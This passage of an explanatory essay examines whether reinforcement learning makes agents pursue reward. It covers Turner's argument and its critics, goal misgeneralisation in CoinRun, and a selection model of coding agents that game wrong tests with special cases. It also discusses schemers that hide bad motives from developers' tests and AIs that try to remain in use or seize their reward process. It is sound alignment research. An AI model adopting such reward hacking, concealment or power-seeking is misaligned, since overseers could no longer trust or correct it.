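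Everitt and colleagues describe how an agent that does not pursue its reward signal could still be trapped in this way. The agent learns what a person wants by watching what she does, a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In one state, a fault makes it misperceive her actions, and she always seems to be trying to stay there. Either a fault in its perception or her liking the place could explain this, and in their example both explanations predict exactly the same observations. If the agent considers faults unlikely, it concludes that she likes the place and stays there for good. They add that such a trap is harder to construct than one for an ordinary reward-maximiser, so these agents may be less vulnerable.

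More fundamentally, it is unclear what the signal is evidence of. The agent's estimate of the sugary drink is badly wrong as a measure of healthiness but accurate as a measure of sweetness, and the update rule is the same under either description. We can call the signal misleading only if we have some independent reason to say that the agent is aiming at health. The designer's wishes provide a standard for a robot, though the robot still has to be built to aim at them. It is much less clear what would provide a standard for a person.

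De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that this commits him to objective values. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose beliefs about what is holy explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. This is a good reply to the objection that evidentialism needs real values in the world. But if there is no holiness, no signal can be accurate or misleading about it, and the case against wireheading relied on the difference between accurate and misleading signals. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything makes our estimates of value accurate.

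*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* accepts that values may be fictional but holds that we can still learn about them through our reward signals, as we learn about Harry Potter through a screen. One commenter objects that the brain may instead treat reward as evidence of where to find more reward. Both accounts allow for learning from reward, but only on the commenter's account would a brain that discovered the reward button have found what it was looking for.

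Sripada thinks that learning can't settle what an agent is aiming at, because an agent can learn better or worse only relative to an aim. On this view, experience doesn't correct a bad reward function the way evidence corrects a bad initial belief. Experience changes the agent's estimates of value, which correspond to beliefs, while the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard. Evidentialism treats basic value, rather than the reward signal, as the fixed standard, and de Font-Reaulx agrees that basic value never changes. The agent also needs some initial assumption about how its signals relate to basic value. It can't test that assumption from the signals alone, because, as the mirror-image worlds show, an agent with exactly reversed basic values could receive all the same signals.

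## The argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

A robot might also ignore the reward button because training never led it to treat reward as a goal or as evidence. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a neural network by ordinary methods will probably have this result. Reward affects the network only by changing it, and the changes build on what the network was doing when the reward arrived. Early in training, it was doing the task. Once the task becomes its goal, the network has a reason to avoid experiences that would change that goal. Turner adds that selecting networks for high reward does not undermine this argument, because it also selects for whatever accompanies reward.

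Each step is open to objections, and Turner has since abandoned one of the steps. In 2023 he also narrowed the argument's scope by adding a note that the essay is about policy gradient methods. These include PPO, which companies have used to train language models.

### The policy gradient update

Consider the simplest case, in which an agent makes one choice and gets one reward. If a network with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, its expected reward is

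$$J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a).$$

To increase $J$, the training program moves $\theta$ in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, which is its gradient. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the network's own actions. The program can therefore estimate it by letting the network act once and then changing the parameters by

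$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The reward only determines how far the parameters move in that direction. In longer tasks, the program makes one such change for each action and uses the return that followed it in place of $r(a)$. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO refines it.

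Suppose the trash robot can put trash away, stay idle or press the button. It keeps a score $\theta_a$ for each action and chooses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. After it takes action $a$, the update adds $\alpha r(a)(1-\pi(a))$ to that action's score and subtracts $\alpha r(a)\pi(b)$ from the score of every other action $b$. With $\alpha=1$, one attempt has these effects:

| Action | Reward | Probability at the start | After it puts trash away once | After it presses the button once |
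|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put trash away | 1 | 0.495 | 0.725 | 0.00002 |
| Stay idle | 0 | 0.495 | 0.267 | 0.00002 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.99996 |

Putting trash away adds 0.505 to its own score and subtracts 0.495 from the score for idling and 0.01 from the score for pressing the button. Pressing the button adds 9.9 to its own score and subtracts 4.95 from each of the other two. Idling earns no reward, so it leaves the scores unchanged.

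The column for trash supports Turner's argument. The button gives ten times as much reward as the task, but this has no influence on a robot that hasn't pressed it. Each piece of trash makes a press less likely, and after ten pieces the probability falls to 0.4%. Even the robot in the last column doesn't seek reward. If someone disconnected the button, each press would give a reward of 0, the update would change nothing, and the robot would keep pressing. Practical versions usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that a reward below the baseline makes an action less likely. A robot trained this way would eventually stop pressing, but only after many unrewarded presses.

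The last column also supports Turner's critics, because a single press is enough to replace the behaviour the designers wanted with the behaviour that gets the most reward. The method would not normally correct this, since it favours the press on average. At the start, 99 attempts in 100 leave the button's score unchanged or slightly lower, but the other one raises it enough to make the average change +0.094. If the program averaged over all three actions before each step, the first step would raise the probability of a press from 1% to 1.12%, and further steps would take it towards certainty.

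### Which computations get the credit

This robot has only three numbers, so it can't care about anything. A real network computes each action through many intermediate steps, and Turner's argument depends on which of those steps the update strengthens.

Turner gives the example of going for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, you may have thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the shop was nearby and that you should take out your wallet. When the pizza tastes good, credit assignment makes such thoughts more likely in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so you haven't become someone who seeks it. Turner accepts that if you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought and moved you towards caring about reward for its own sake.

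He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its associations with pleasure. Under the new name, it sounds odd to assume that an agent will want reward. Whether the name fully describes reward's role depends on the algorithm. It describes what reward does in the policy gradient formula, but in AIXI's formula reward is also the quantity that the agent's plans maximise.

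Turner originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. A critic pointed out that training also creates new computations. Language models, for example, learn to process the meanings of words, which they can't have done at the start of training. If training can create that ability, it might also create reasoning about reward. In November 2022 Turner withdrew his claim as a general one. In the revised essay, he says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

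In a footnote, Turner suggests a weaker version of the argument, that training extends existing concepts more easily than it creates new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals. This is plausible, but it only means that reasoning about reward would take longer to appear in a network that has no concept of reward.

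### Why early training might favour the task

Suppose a robot learns to put trash away in a blue room. Nobody expects it to reason that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and then to care about blue walls because that reasoning was reinforced. Turner asks why anyone should expect it to reason this way about reward. In a reply to a critic, he adds that a network learning to get out of mazes has to tell exits from walls, so training must build some representation of the maze, but the network doesn't have to represent where the reward is stored in a computer's memory.

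Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might work, gives two further reasons why an agent might not come to want reward itself in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. First, if credit goes mainly to whatever was active just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself arrives slightly too late to receive it. He calls the second reason "finders keepers". The brain learns from prediction errors, so once one concept predicts a reward accurately, no error remains from which the brain could learn to value another. For example, a child learns that candy is good. When she learns years later that certain neural signals accompany candy, she doesn't come to want the signals, because candy already predicts the reward.

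The comparison with blue walls is weaker when training is varied. A robot that works in many rooms will see walls of many colours, but all its successes will have reward in common. Turner acknowledges that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, every task can strengthen thoughts about reward, whereas only mazes strengthen maze-solving. He answers that such training selects just as strongly for doing each rewarded activity, and that an interest in reward is only one of the motives that would produce this behaviour. This leaves open which motive is easiest for a network to learn.

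"Finders keepers" protects the first goal only as long as that goal predicts reward accurately. Whenever the grader rewards bad work or fails to reward good work, the prediction is wrong again, and another concept can get the credit.

### Why a robot that cares about trash would avoid the button

In the worked example, a single press reduced the robot's chance of putting trash away on the next attempt from 49.5% to about 0.002%. The robot could not foresee this, but a more intelligent robot that cared about trash could, and would have a strong reason not to press. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason: they care about things such as their dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring.

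Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). His example is that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AI might have more direct methods, such as changing its own code so that it stops learning.

The argument requires that the robot already care about trash, and understand how it would be changed by reward, before it first presses the button. Turner therefore advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot understands its effects, just as parents should keep cocaine away from infants.

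Critics discussed a variant in which an agent has been trained to want raspberries, which each give a reward of 1, and then learns of a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. Turner expects the agent to avoid the blueberry, because getting it would make the agent want blueberries instead. One critic replied that an agent able to predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible planner would go for the blueberry. But this assumes that the agent chooses plans by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. An agent that judges plans by the number of raspberries has no reason to pursue the higher reward.

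A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that eating the blueberry changes the agent's goal only if training reinforces the desire for blueberries. Suppose the agent eats it while thinking that a high reward now will protect its ability to get raspberries later. Training may then strengthen that thought and leave the original goal intact. So an agent that cares only about its task could have a reason to collect reward.

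Byrnes considers it a strong default, but not inevitable, that agents that care about the distant future will resist changes to their desires. People often welcome how their desires change with age, and an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept a change. It may also be unable to prevent one. An agent that succeeds in preventing changes protects bad goals as well as good ones, like the realistic agent that keeps whatever utility function it starts with.

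### Exploration and the convergence theorems

Some theorems seem to show that reinforcement learning must end in a policy that maximizes reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for the states that can follow it. If one distant state has a huge reward, the states next to it gain value, then the states next to those, until the estimates settle and the best policy leads to the reward from any state.

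Turner argues that if such a theorem applied to people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person's learning algorithm would eventually send them there to take it. This doesn't happen because the theorems assume that the learner has complete information about its environment or tries everything in it, and a person who tried everything would soon die.

In a discussion under *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes writes that most reinforcement learning algorithms, given infinite time in a finite, fully explored environment, produce an agent whose actions maximise reward. Otherwise, he says, "all bets are off".

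The policy gradient formula shows why exploration matters. Averaged over the robot's possible actions, the change in the button's score is

$$\alpha\,\pi(\text{button})\,\big[r(\text{button})-\bar r\,\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the robot's current average reward. If the probability of a press is zero, so is the change, however large the reward. If the probability stayed at 1%, the robot would have a 63% chance of pressing at least once in 100 attempts. If it were one in a billion, a million attempts would give it only about one chance in a thousand. A training run of ordinary length could then end with the robot still putting trash away, even though the theorem correctly describes an endless run.

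This reasoning works best for a button that the agent would have to go out of its way to find, and is much weaker when reward and task differ slightly all the time. Suppose people rate an AI's answers and tend to prefer confident ones. The AI can discover this without unusual exploration, because its ordinary answers already vary in confidence. It can then do a little better in almost every episode by predicting what the raters will like. A critic of Turner's essay considers this the normal situation. The critic argues that incomplete exploration would keep an agent pursuing the task only if reward matched the task almost perfectly everywhere the agent does go.

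### The comparison with evolution

A common argument for the objective reading is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it will produce agents that try to get high reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning fails for evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, but it did not produce people whose aim in life is to maximise copies of their genes. Selecting agents for an outcome therefore does not always produce agents that pursue it.

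He also explains why the rule fails. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that cares about reward scores no better than one that cares about red objects.

The comparison with evolution counters the claim that selection automatically produces reward-seeking, but it is much weaker evidence that reward-seeking is unlikely. One critic points out that people have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who thrive, and that further selection would probably strengthen it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim at it. That obstacle doesn't apply to a network that already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

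The claim about equal selection also requires that reward and its accompaniments always coincide during training. If the grader makes a mistake in two episodes out of a hundred, an agent that correctly predicts the grader can score higher in those two than an agent that does the task. Turner's critic regards a higher score as a strong initial reason to expect training to produce the agent that predicts the grader. Turner answers that this explains why training ought to produce that agent but not how it would. The higher score does favor that agent, but whether training produces it depends on what the network can easily learn and how long training continues.

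### Gwern on planning algorithms and learned planners

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that Turner's conclusion is false for model-based algorithms, a large and important class. These algorithms plan using a model of their environment, whereas model-free ones adjust their behaviour without planning. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible sequences of moves. A neural network estimates how promising each position is, and the search corrects the network's mistakes as it looks further ahead. Gwern regards the network as a store of shortcuts for the search, and argues that the whole system aims only at reward. Such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends on whether they win, not on the margin.

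Turner agrees that an agent optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for reward, as AIXI's does. He denies that AlphaZero is such an agent, because its search relies on learned estimates, which may track winning or something stranger instead of the reward signal. Gwern answers that a long enough search would remove any error in these estimates. This is correct in principle, but no computer could search every possible game of Go.

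Neither side can use AlphaZero to show whether such a system would choose reward over its task. In the game it plans over, winning and getting the reward are the same event, so a program whose goal was winning would play the same way as one whose goal was reward.

Gwern's second objection applies even within the limits Turner set in 2023. A model-free method such as REINFORCE can train a network that contains a learning or planning algorithm, and that inner algorithm may pursue reward.

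His example is a machine with two levers, one of which gives more reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers after training ends, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and it trains on machines whose levers are sometimes swapped. After training, when its parameters are fixed, it still adapts to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switching to the other.

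To see why it might take five, suppose the good lever pays three times in four, the bad one pays once in four, and the initial probability that someone has just swapped them is 1%. The lever that was good is three times as likely to fail after a swap, so each failure triples the odds that there has been one. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 81 to 99 after four failures and 243 to 99 after five. A swap is then more likely than not, so it is better to change levers. REINFORCE rewards networks that behave as if they made this calculation, though the algorithm doesn't make it.

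The first network fits Turner's thesis, but the second is a counterexample to any version that covers all model-free training. Knowing that the outer method only strengthens behaviour doesn't tell us what kind of behaviour it has strengthened. Evolution doesn't plan either, but it produced people who plan. The second network still doesn't qualify as a reward-seeker in the full sense, because it has no task apart from getting reward. It may treat its past rewards as evidence about which lever is better, and the experiment can't distinguish this from wanting the rewards.

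### Byrnes on agents that plan with learned values

An agent that plans doesn't necessarily aim at reward, because it may judge its plans by something else. In many designs, it can't query the real reward function to find out what reward a plan would produce, and it sees rewards only after it has acted. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* that when such an agent makes a complex plan, it generally evaluates the plan with its learned value function, which training has shaped to approximate future reward. That approximation can be far off in situations the agent has never experienced.

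His clearest example is an addictive drug. The reward function in a person's brain would give a high reward for taking it, but someone who has never taken it may judge the plan to be bad, and that judgment determines what they do. People may even change the reward function to match their values, as when some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

Byrnes had earlier described such a system as an agent with desires plus a demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward and knows how much the agent wanted what happened. If the agent wanted something by 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desire. It understands nothing about the world, so it adjusts the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about. In Byrnes's description, the agent and the demon together maximise reward, but the agent alone pursues its desires.

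Suppose the trash robot works like this. From experience, it values putting a piece of trash away at 1. It has never pressed the button, so it values pressing at 0, although it has read that the button gives a reward of 10. It puts the trash away. Then somebody makes it press the button once, and it moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the reward it got:

$$0+0.2\times(10-0)=2.$$

The robot now values pressing the button more than putting trash away, and presses it whenever possible. As in the policy gradient example, the information that pressing the button gives a reward of 10 had no effect until the robot received that reward.

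A planner might not separate its knowledge from its values in this way. If its value function can learn from descriptions, just reading about the button could raise the estimate above 1. Byrnes thinks that people's values respond weakly to hearsay, since nobody becomes addicted to cocaine by reading about it. This is good evidence about people, but an engineer could build an agent that values plans by the reward its world model predicts. That agent's objective would be reward, the objective that Turner denies.

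Byrnes also disagrees with the optimistic conclusion that learned values will stay safely different from reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that continued learning keeps pushing the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes.

Designers could stop this process by preventing further changes to the agent's desires at some point. But the agent would then face new situations with desires it formed in familiar ones, and those desires would no longer be corrected. Byrnes sees this as a choice between two dangers and offers no solution. He agrees with Turner that an agent won't necessarily pursue reward, but expects continued learning to bring it closer to doing so.

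### Reward as the researchers' target

Another reply is that reward may not be the trained network's goal, as Turner argues, but it is the goal of the researchers who design reinforcement learning algorithms. They want systems that get high reward on many tasks without using too much data or computing power. When an algorithm gets less reward than it could, they improve it or replace it with a better one.

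Turner's argument for his forecast relies on limitations of present methods. If a network misses some source of reward because it explores poorly, researchers will often treat the failure as a defect to fix. The reply predicts, for example, that Dreamer, an algorithm designed to perform well across many kinds of task, will produce networks that act more like maximisers of their reward function than networks from experiments where researchers only needed something good enough to study.

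Turner doubted that this pressure would be strong enough to make networks care about reward. Another reason for doubt is that researchers want high scores as a sign of ability. If a robot got its score by pressing a button, they would discard the result and remove the button. They select for cheating only when they fail to notice it, so they select less strongly for pursuing reward itself than for doing well on tests that look legitimate.

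### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

In December 2025 Turner withdrew an argument that the 2022 essay had relied on. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning. At that stage an agent wouldn't know about reward, so training would first strengthen thoughts about the task. Similarly, people seem to come to care about their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

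Language models differ because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, and so have the concept of reward before anyone rewards them. If a model already has thoughts about reward during its first rewarded task, credit assignment can strengthen them from the start. Turner says he had been picturing a robot whose trainer presses a button, and had not yet properly understood language models. He did warn in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model.

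This seriously weakens the argument. The remaining reasons to expect a goal other than reward are that such a goal might be easier to learn and that an agent might protect it once it had formed. Neither lets us predict which goal a language model will form first. Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two reasons besides the one that changed his mind. Models have been trained on text saying that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may act accordingly once they regard themselves as clever AIs. It also seems easy to make a language model put reward first, since one could tell it to.

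He keeps three claims. One is that reward is not an agent's goal by definition, and none of the replies touches this.

Another argument is that in realistic settings reward functions only determine how training changes an agent, and don't represent goals. The three-action robot partly supports this, because subtracting a constant from every reward affects its learning without changing the ranking, as in the hungry-thirsty experiment. If each reward is 1 lower, the robot learns nothing when it puts trash away, but one idle attempt raises the probability of putting trash away to 0.72. But the average update stays the same. Over many attempts the preferences still determine the direction of training, so it seems too strong to say that the reward function doesn't express them at all.

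The last claim is a forecast that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily try to maximise their reward signal. Turner treats cheating on tests as a different phenomenon. He has said he would be proved wrong if standard training, without instructions or examples that favour reward, produced a system that chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. A second forecast has a stricter test, which requires evidence that the system isn't just imitating what it has read about badly behaved AIs.

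These conditions are stricter than the 2022 essay's definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't require tampering. An agent that always took the reward but never interfered with how people assigned it would meet that definition without contradicting the forecast.

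## Which motives selection by reward favours

Turner's forecast concerns one motive, the pursuit of reward. But graders score behaviour, and quite different motives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. One can therefore treat reward as an external test, as in the evaluation reading, and ask which motives would do well on it.

### Agents that pursued a correlate of reward

An agent can do well in training with a goal other than its designer's. The CoinRun agent was an early demonstration, because it still dodged obstacles and ran right when the coin was elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and so gets little reward. It differs from specification gaming, in which an agent gets a high reward for something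 the designer didn't intend.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or to go right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different correlates of reward, neither of which was the coin.

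The agent's score in the new levels is a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing some goal with the probability if it is following a policy that hasn't been optimised for anything. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and a 0.07 probability for the path of a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable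 in larger environments.

Training may favour pursuing something correlated with the real goal because the correlate is simpler to detect or because the agent encounters it more often. In one experiment, an agent got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the agent was later tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

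Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour in new levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. Once the coin's position varied in training, running to the end no longer always brought the reward.

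These agents saw only the game's images, so they had little chance to form a goal about reward itself, whereas a language model that has read about reinforcement learning could.

### A causal graph for a coding agent

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) compares such goals by how far each would cause its own selection. The paper defines a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the AI believes will lead to some outcome. The term describes the AI's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for each goal. A motivation gains influence when the actions it leads to get high reward, because training then strengthens the computations behind them.

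Their example is a coding agent. In each episode, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges the work. The main line of causes is:

$$\text{actions}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{judge's score}\end{matrix}\;\to\;\text{reward}\;\to\;\text{influence in deployment}\;\to\;\text{long-run power}$$

Deployment here means the period when the AI does useful work for its developers or their customers.

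A reward-seeker aims at reward. It is one kind of fitness-seeker, an agent that aims at influence in deployment or at something that closely causes it. A schemer aims at a later effect in the same causal chain, such as long-run power, and wants training to select it only as a means to that end. An agent with a mixture of narrow motives aims at earlier steps in the chain, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge. The intended motive, doing what the developers asked, is not part of this chain. It usually leads the agent to pass tests, but not when a test is wrong.

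Suppose a task has ten tests, two of which contradict the developers' instructions. Code that follows the instructions passes eight. An agent can pass all ten by adding special cases for the two wrong tests. A judge also gives up to 5 points, and doesn't notice the special cases when the code is tidy.

| Motive | Tests passed | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers asked | 8 | 4 | 12 |
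| Pass tests, and nothing else | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Pass tests and please the judge | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Get reward | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Have influence in deployment | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Gain long-run power | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The agent that cares only about tests writes messy code and loses points with the judge. The agent with the intended motive loses 2 points when it fails tests that are themselves wrong. If only one episode in ten has wrong tests, its average disadvantage is 0.2 points, but that pressure continues throughout training. The last four motives lead to the same behaviour, so selection by reward does not favour any one of them over the others.

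Now suppose a better judge spots special cases and deducts 3 points for them. An agent that used them would get 11, less than the 12 for following the instructions. But a reward-seeker that foresaw the deduction would follow the instructions and also get 12. Better grading can therefore stop reward-seekers from outscoring agents with the intended motive, but it doesn't make those agents outscore a competent reward-seeker.

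Developers can change the instructions instead of the grading. If they tell the AI during training that passing every test is what matters for this task, an AI that follows instructions gets 14. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss this method, known as inoculation prompting, as a way to help the intended motive survive training.

The lower reward might also lead training to change the AI's beliefs but not its motive. The AI could come to believe that its developers want special cases. It would then behave like a reward-seeker in training, but would stop once someone convinced it that the developers didn't want them.

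Whether training favours a goal sometimes depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the training program copies each reward into a log file that has no effect on training. An agent that wants a high number in the log earns high reward as long as its best method is to write high-scoring code. If it learns to edit the file, it can raise that number without increasing its reward, and training no longer favours it.

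A schemer can also lose reward, because it may give some up to copy itself to another computer or to do deliberately poor work on safety research, and it may mistake a trap for a real opportunity. A mixture of narrow motives may need a new motive for each new kind of grader, whereas a reward-seeker can work out what the grader rewards. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow motive for each could be enough.

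### Reward within an episode and beyond it

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) compares two employees who both aim for good performance reviews. One simply values good reviews, while the other wants a raise to buy a nicer house. Similarly, an AI that understands its training might try to score well for the sake of the score or for some later purpose.

An AI that wants reward may be more like the first employee or the second, depending on how far ahead it looks. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the AI to care about the consequences of its actions. Training doesn't penalise the AI for ignoring what happens after the episode. An AI that wants reward only within the episode has no reason to plan beyond it. One that wants as much reward as possible over all time may behave well now to gain power later, and Carlsmith then counts it as a schemer even though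 its goal is reward.

In the episode with two wrong tests, suppose that using special cases would still earn 14, but that the developers would find them afterwards and withdraw the AI. Following the instructions would earn 12 now and 12 in each of ten later episodes, or 132 in total. An AI that cares only about the current episode would use the special cases, while one that cares about all its future reward would follow the instructions. Training rewards using the special cases more, so it works against the longer-term goal in this case, but not when both goals lead to the same choice.

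*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a single conversation can contain several episodes in this sense. If developers give the AI a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the report is its own episode. An AI that cares only about the current episode would then admit to cheating, since doing so can't reduce the reward for the earlier work. If an AI instead regards its entire deployment as one long episode, seizing control of the reward process becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

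Which part of the grading process the AI cares about also matters. Good test results, a high rating from the judge and a large number in the computer's memory nearly always occur together in training. Carlsmith expects that AIs that care about different parts could behave very differently when one occurs without the others.

### What happens when grading stops or bad behaviour pays

Developers can try to tell some of these motives apart by giving the AI a real opportunity to get high reward for behaviour they don't want. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, as opposed to a trap, which relies on deceiving the AI. For example, developers could give the AI control of its own training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

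| Motive | When developers offer reward for bad behaviour | When grading stops |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers asked | Refuses, unless it takes the offer as an instruction | Goes on doing what they ask |
| Get reward in this episode | Accepts | May act as if grading continued, or follow its other motives |
| Have influence in deployment | Refuses, to avoid removal | Tries to remain in use |
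| Gain long-run power | Probably refuses, to avoid discovery | Seeks power when it safely can |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Depends on the motives | Depends on the motives, but may go on as in training |

Accepting the offer is fairly strong evidence of a bad motive, but refusing it is weak evidence of a good one, because an AI that wants influence or long-run power also has reason to refuse. Even a reward-seeker might refuse if it suspects the developers will interrupt it before it receives the reward.

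The test can also make the remaining problem harder to find. Suppose developers think there is a 40% chance that their AI has the intended motive, a 40% chance that it seeks reward within the episode, and a 20% chance that it seeks influence or long-run power. If the test catches every reward-seeker and nothing else, an AI that passes has a 67% chance of having the intended motive and a 33% chance of seeking influence or long-run power. The chance of a bad motive has fallen from 60% to 33%, but an AI that still has a bad motive would conceal it.

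Developers who keep retraining an AI until it passes their tests may make this worse, because they could teach a reward-seeker to distrust honest offers or conceal what it wants. Their tests also affect which AI is deployed, so getting the highest reward in training no longer guarantees selection. An AI that aims directly at deployment then has an advantage over one that aims only at reward. Redwood Research warns that developers facing commercial competition might settle for an AI that has merely stopped showing signs of a bad motive.

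A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when nobody is grading it. Suppose it thinks careful work has a 1% chance of receiving a reward of 14 points, while its other motives make stopping early worth 1 point. If it weights the reward by that probability, careful work is worth 0.14 points, so it stops early. But it might act as if it were certainly in training, however unlikely that seems, and do the work.

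Training somewhat favours the second kind of reward-seeker, because the first kind sometimes slacks off when it wrongly thinks nobody is grading it. This advantage is weak if the AI is always less sure during training than in deployment that grading has stopped. Developers could also keep grading and training the AI throughout deployment, in which case the question of how it behaves once grading stops wouldn't arise.

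### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical account of when reward-seeking would take over. *Physics of RL* (2026) divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. If a share $p$ of attempts is of the reward-seeking kind, the expected reward in one training environment is

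$$J=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts and $b$ is the average reward of the others. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, training increases $p$. But training also improves the AI's ordinary skill at the task, which raises $b$. If $b$ catches up while $p$ is still small, reward-seeking never takes over.

With more environments, reward-seeking may spread faster. The habit of asking what the grader wants can transfer from one environment to another, while skill at a particular task may not. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose there are $N$ environments, and a fraction $c$ of each change in the tendency to seek reward carries over to every other environment. The log-odds of reward-seeking then grow at the rate

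$$\alpha K\,p(1-p)(a-b),\qquad K=1+(N-1)c,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the advantage $a-b$ stays constant for a time $T$ and then disappears, reward-seeking takes over roughly when

$$\alpha\,(a-b)\,T\,K>\frac{1}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the initial share of reward-seeking attempts. Let $\alpha(a-b)T$ be 100 and $c$ be 0.5. If one attempt in 1,000 seeks reward at the start, it takes about 20 environments for reward-seeking to win. If one in 10,000 does, it takes about 200. In the fuller model, where the skills change gradually, the boundary between the two outcomes is also close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

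The result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as other skills. One commenter objects that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of a general habit of following instructions. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, and concedes that this is probably unrealistic. It proposes testing the model on small training runs in which researchers can measure each quantity.

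Variety had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where it led agents towards the designer's goal because the reward always matched the coin. If a coding agent's graders make different mistakes in different environments, variety discourages narrow habits and favours a motive to pursue whatever each grader rewards. If the graders make no mistakes, following instructions earns as much reward everywhere as reward-seeking does, so reward-seeking may never have the advantage that the model depends on.

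### What selection leaves open

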